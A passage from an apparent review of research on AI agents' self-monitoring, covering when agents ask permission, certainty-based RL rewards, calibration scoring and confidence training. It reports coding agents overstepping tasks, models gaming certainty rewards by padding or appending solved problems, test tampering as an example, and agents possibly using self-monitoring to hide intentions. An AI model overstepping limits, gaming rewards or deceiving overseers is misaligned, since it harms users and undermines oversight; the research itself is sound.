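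Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differed in one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. One model's rate of choosing to act differed by 52.5 points between equivalent ways of asking the question.

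The models also asked less often when they had to do the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. The largest drop was from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the decrease may reflect safer choices, since the tool version did not propose an action and an agent could therefore pick one that needed no approval. Even so, developers cannot assume that a model will ask when doing a task just because it recommends asking when judging an action.

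Coding agents show the same weakness on riskier work. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 versions of instructions for maintaining software systems, with the usual confirmation prompts turned off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. They were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that the action would affect a shared or live system.

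Asking before every action is also a poor solution, because people who approve nearly all requests may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone and require extra confirmation if it can't. Some participants had also seen agents go beyond the task while staying within their permitted folders, so access limits alone don't ensure that an agent does only what the user wanted.

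Written rules can reduce the number of questions an agent asks. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy, they followed it with at least 97.3% accuracy, averaged across the kinds of case. A developer can use such a policy to settle the predictable cases and have the agent ask about the rest.

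## What happens when agents are trained on their own signals

Training can shape an agent's signals, so a developer doesn't have to rely on whatever signals the finished agent has. Researchers have added modules that monitor the agent, rewarded it for being certain, and scored its predictions of whether it would be right.

### Modules that an agent learns to ignore

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* tests whether monitoring modules help a small agent survive. The agent moves around a ring with five food sources and two predators. It earns 1 point for eating and loses 5 when a predator catches it. In a harder version, the predators switch between aggressive and passive phases, 30% of the food is poisonous, and the agent's observations are noisy.

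One module estimated the agent's confidence and measured its surprise. Another predicted the agent's hidden states five steps ahead. A third estimated how much was happening and adjusted how heavily the agent discounted future rewards. The first two modules learned to predict hidden states through auxiliary losses, which are training objectives added to the main task. The agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs, which it could use or ignore.

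The agent did not use the signals from its modules. Over 20 random seeds, the modules gave no significant benefit in either version of the task, and their outputs became almost constant. Confidence had a standard deviation below 0.006 in every run, and the third module changed the discount factor by less than 0.03%.

The study also directly tested whether the signals affected the agent's decisions. Every 100 steps, it shifted one signal by 0.5, recalculated the agent's action probabilities and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. If the shift changed the chances of moving left, staying and moving right from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the divergence would be about 0.025. Shifting the confidence signal produced an average divergence below 0.00001.

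This perturbation test is an easy way to check whether an agent uses a signal, but it detects only effects on the next action. It could miss a signal that works by changing how the agent learns. A large divergence would show that the signal affects the agent's decisions, but not that it improves them.

The failure probably occurred because the modules calculate their outputs from hidden states the agent already has, so the outputs add no information. The study therefore connected the modules to the agent's decisions. Low confidence now increased the reward for exploring, high surprise triggered an exchange of information between the agent's layers, and the predicted hidden states went straight to the network that chooses actions. The table shows the results in the harder version after 50,000 steps.

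| Agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules added on | 0.90 |
| Modules wired in | 1.08 |
| Only the predicted hidden states wired in | 1.04 |
| Only confidence wired in | 0.96 |
| Only surprise wired in | 0.94 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| Larger network, no modules | 1.18 |

The agent with the modules wired in outscored the agent with them added on by 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, p = 0.06). It did no better than an agent without the modules (*d* = 0.15, p = 0.67). A plain network with about as many parameters scored highest, although its lead over the wired-in agent was not significant either. The wired-in agent may have outscored the add-on version because of the extra inputs to its decision network, whatever they contained. Feeding random numbers into the same inputs would test this, but the study did not do so.

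### A controller for learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a design in which an agent's own signals control how it learns. A model currently learns essentially nothing after deployment, and engineers decide what data it trains on, in what order and with what objective. In the proposed design, a controller called System M would make these decisions.

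System M would monitor quantities such as prediction error and uncertainty, and use them to direct System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. It could select what they learn from, change their objectives, or switch them from acting in the world to replaying memories. It would do this by opening and closing data paths, so the agent could not ignore its signals the way the predator-prey agent did.

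The rules that link signals to actions would stay fixed throughout an agent's life. An outer process modelled on evolution would find them by running simulated lifetimes and adjusting the agents' starting design to improve the results. This would take a huge amount of computation, because each lifetime provides only one data point and the process may need millions. System M also needs good uncertainty estimates from the two learners, which in turn need System M in order to learn well. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting in simple environments and gradually making them harder.

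They call the design a blueprint and have not built it. The predator-prey results suggest caution, because a signal built into an agent's decision-making will influence its decisions, but the agent may still do no better than one without the signal.

### Certainty as a reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs correct answers or a program that can check the model's work. A certainty reward needs neither. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained language models with GRPO but replaced the reward for correctness with a measure called self-certainty. For each token, it is the divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's own distribution:

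self-certainty = −(1/*V*) × Σ ln(*V* × P(token))

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and the sum runs over every token in it. The reward for an answer is the average over its tokens. With only two possible tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. DeepConf's measure of token confidence is very similar but uses only the most likely tokens.

The model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training favoured those with the highest self-certainty. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are coding tests.

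| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came close to the other rewards in mathematics and beat them in coding, which the training did not cover. The gain in mathematics came quickly. After ten training steps, the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K, higher than its final score.

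Some of the improvement probably came from abilities the models already had. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training on self-certainty raised its score to 71.1%. *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise reports that such rewards help base models early in training but do little for models already trained to follow instructions.

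### Why certainty rewards work at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. They work this out in detail for the reward that favours the most common answer. In an idealised version, each round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates move in the same direction, but less far.

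Sharpening can raise accuracy without changing the model's preferred answer to any question. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer to each of three questions, and gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. If it prefers the right answer to two of the questions, its average accuracy is about 53%. Complete sharpening makes it always give its preferred answer, which raises accuracy to 67%. If it prefers the right answer to only one question, the same process lowers accuracy from 47% to 33%.

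The reward therefore works only if the model's certainty is already a good guide to correctness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions.

To see whether training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward based on the entropy of its answers. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its original answer, whether right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. The researchers also chose six problems on which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong. Training on any one of them still led the model to solve two problems it had not seen in training.

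### How certainty rises without accuracy

He and colleagues also trained the model on a set of about 17,000 problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the most common answer worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, this happened after about 1,000 steps.

They compared five rewards, which failed in different ways:

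- Multiplying the token probabilities favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief.
- The two entropy rewards average over tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict. The model padded its answers with repetition.
- Self-certainty and agreement with the most common answer degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed during a single pass through the problems.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score the answers of the model being trained. After about 100 steps, the model had learned another way to raise its score, which was to append a second problem that was already solved. This text was very predictable to the fixed copy, so the reward rose, but accuracy collapsed.

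This exploitation did not happen when the model being trained also did the scoring. Self-certainty also separated that model's right answers from its wrong ones better than it did in a model trained on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents the exploitation, but longer experiments by He and colleagues suggest that it may only delay the decline.

### Why more training problems can make it worse

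With a reward for agreement, more data can make training less reliable, although it usually has the opposite effect. He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward consistently rose while accuracy fell. In extreme cases, a model trained this way gives the same answer to every problem.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this as a race between two processes. In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, and the model leans towards one answer on some problems and the other on the rest. Training strengthens each of these leanings, but this effect weakens as the number of problems grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The problems also share some parameters, such as a general bias towards one answer. Training on any problem changes these shared parameters, so the effect on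 them does not weaken as problems are added. With enough problems, a small random bias has time to grow and take over before the model settles on separate answers.

When the model draws three answers per problem, the average push towards its preferred answer is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the probability of that answer. The push is greatest, at about 0.096, when *p* is about 0.79. The number of problems at which collapse begins is approximately

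*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(0.096/*F*))

where δ is the size of the initial random bias and λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer. Suppose δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. A model that starts with *p* at 0.55 would collapse with about 340 problems, while one that starts at 0.70 could handle about 3,400. Above 0.79, a small shared bias shrinks instead of growing, so the model never collapses this way.

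Simulations confirmed the formula's main predictions. In a small transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. But the theory did no better at predicting which of the transformer's training runs would collapse than a rule that always predicted collapse. One reason is that training changes how strongly the problems affect one another.

He et al. expect more from rewards that come from outside the model, such as those from running its code or checking its proofs with software. A proof checker's result does not depend on how certain the model is.

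### Scoring honest predictions

Training can also have the model predict whether its answer is right and penalise bad predictions. A common penalty is the Brier score. If *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (*c* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

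The stated confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *c* equals *p*, so a model gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Most simple penalties do not have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *c* and *y*, reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so training would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

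The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. Reporting 60% every time would give a perfect ECE but an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for reporting each answer's true chance.

On its own, the Brier score leaves a loophole, because a model could give answers it knows to be wrong, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues close it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by combining the score with the usual reward for a right answer:

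reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The expected reward is then *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². It is still highest when the model's stated confidence *c* equals *p*, and because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grades don't depend on a model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and testing models this way encourages them to make up answers, because a guess might earn a point and admitting ignorance never does. The table compares the expected rewards when a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

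| Response | Right-or-wrong grading | Right-or-wrong grading minus the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Best guess, 30% confidence | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward still favours guessing, but the model has to label the guess accurately. A separate rule, such as a payoff threshold, can then determine whether the user sees the answer.

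### What trained confidence measures

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might learn to detect when it is wrong, or only which topics it is bad at. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, using ten small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. Before each answer, they predicted the probability they would assign to the correct option, and training penalised the squared error of this prediction. The researchers then tested the models on topics left out of training.

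Before training, the models' verbal confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the confidence was measured with a probe rather than taken from their words, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether right or wrong:

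consistency = 1 − entropy / maximum entropy

If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence signal that follows accuracy would be very low here, and one that follows consistency would be high.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence followed accuracy in arithmetic and consistency in medicine.

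| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The reason seems to be how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were all similar, whereas a medical test on ophthalmology could follow training on quite different specialties. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine. The further an individual question was from the training data, the more closely confidence also followed consistency.

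Yax and colleagues suggest that the models first learn to read how strongly they favour an answer, and later learn how well they tend to do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. In their account, only the first skill transfers across subjects. A model can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one, so on unfamiliar subjects its confidence may not reveal its most consistent errors. Comparing several of its answers to the same question has the same weakness.

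A developer should therefore train and test an agent's confidence on questions like those it will face. The results may not extend to larger models or to models that reason before they answer.

### Shorter reasoning from confidence training

Confidence training can also change how a model works. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with CoDE-Stop, tested this. It started from the observation that models often keep reasoning after they have a confident answer. One model typically wrote about 1,800 more tokens after its confidence first reached 95%, although further reasoning at that level improved accuracy very little on average.

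Their training method has four steps:

1. The model reasons through a problem as usual.
2. At points where it wrote "Wait", the software gets a provisional answer and calculates the average probability of its tokens.
3. Training teaches the model to state this figure as a percentage when asked for its confidence at that point.
4. The process repeats with new problems and the updated model.

After training on about 600 mathematics problems, four models used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across tests of mathematics, science and coding, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. The training does not reward short reasoning, and the finished models run without a stopping rule or a request for their confidence.

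The researchers repeated the training with other targets to find out whether confidence itself was responsible.

| What the model learned to predict | Change in tokens, Gemma | Change in tokens, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Confidence figures shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Its position in the reasoning | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the provisional answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

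Shuffling the confidence figures removed the benefit, so the benefit depends on matching each point in the reasoning to the right level of confidence. The training target was the model's own token probability, not whether the answer was right, so the method could teach a model to report high confidence in a wrong answer. Training on correctness shortened reasoning less, perhaps because a right-or-wrong label is cruder than a percentage.

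Hosseini and colleagues do not establish why learning to report confidence shortens reasoning. But their result shows that a signal can change an agent's behaviour without a direct connection to its decisions, unlike the add-on modules in the predator-prey study. The two studies differ in so many ways, including network size, that the reason for this difference is unclear.

### Is better self-monitoring safer?

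The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* argues for improving self-monitoring on safety grounds. Developers plan to use language models in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A model that reasons well but misses its own mistakes could produce persuasive errors that researchers fail to catch. Better self-monitoring might also make a model's behavior more consistent. A coding agent might notice that tampering with a test conflicts with most of its training and instructions, and stop before doing it. An agent with long-term memory might reject a new goal that conflicts with its existing ones.

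The argument depends on the agent's values already being mostly good, because self-monitoring would make a badly aligned agent more consistent and competent in pursuing bad goals. The essay also accepts that self-monitoring would speed up the development of more capable AI and could hide misalignment, making it harder to fix. Its author leans towards thinking the benefits outweigh these risks but is unsure.

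One reader objected that models flatter people and produce plausible errors because training rewards this, so better self-monitoring might help much more with code than with conversation. The author agreed that better self-monitoring would not remove this incentive. The experiments with certainty rewards show a similar problem, because a model rewarded for certainty can become more certain even as its answers get worse.

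Christopher Ackerman, who designed the Delegate Game, describes a more direct danger. An agent that can monitor and control its internal states may be able to hide its intentions and deceive people. To do so, it would probably need to anticipate its own behaviour, which is close to what his Second Chance Game tests. Few models clearly passed that test, so the ability seems limited for now, but newer models generally did better in both games.

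Dupoux and colleagues raise further concerns about agents that direct their own learning. Such agents would be harder to keep to their intended objectives, so people may need ways to audit and override System M. They could also pursue their internal signals to their own harm, as animals do in addiction. And if they learn and behave in a humanlike way, people may trust them more than they should.

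The evidence that self-monitoring improves capability is stronger than the evidence that it improves safety. Confidence training has already reduced the compute needed for reasoning without a clear loss of accuracy, but the claims about stable values and concealment are supported mainly by argument.
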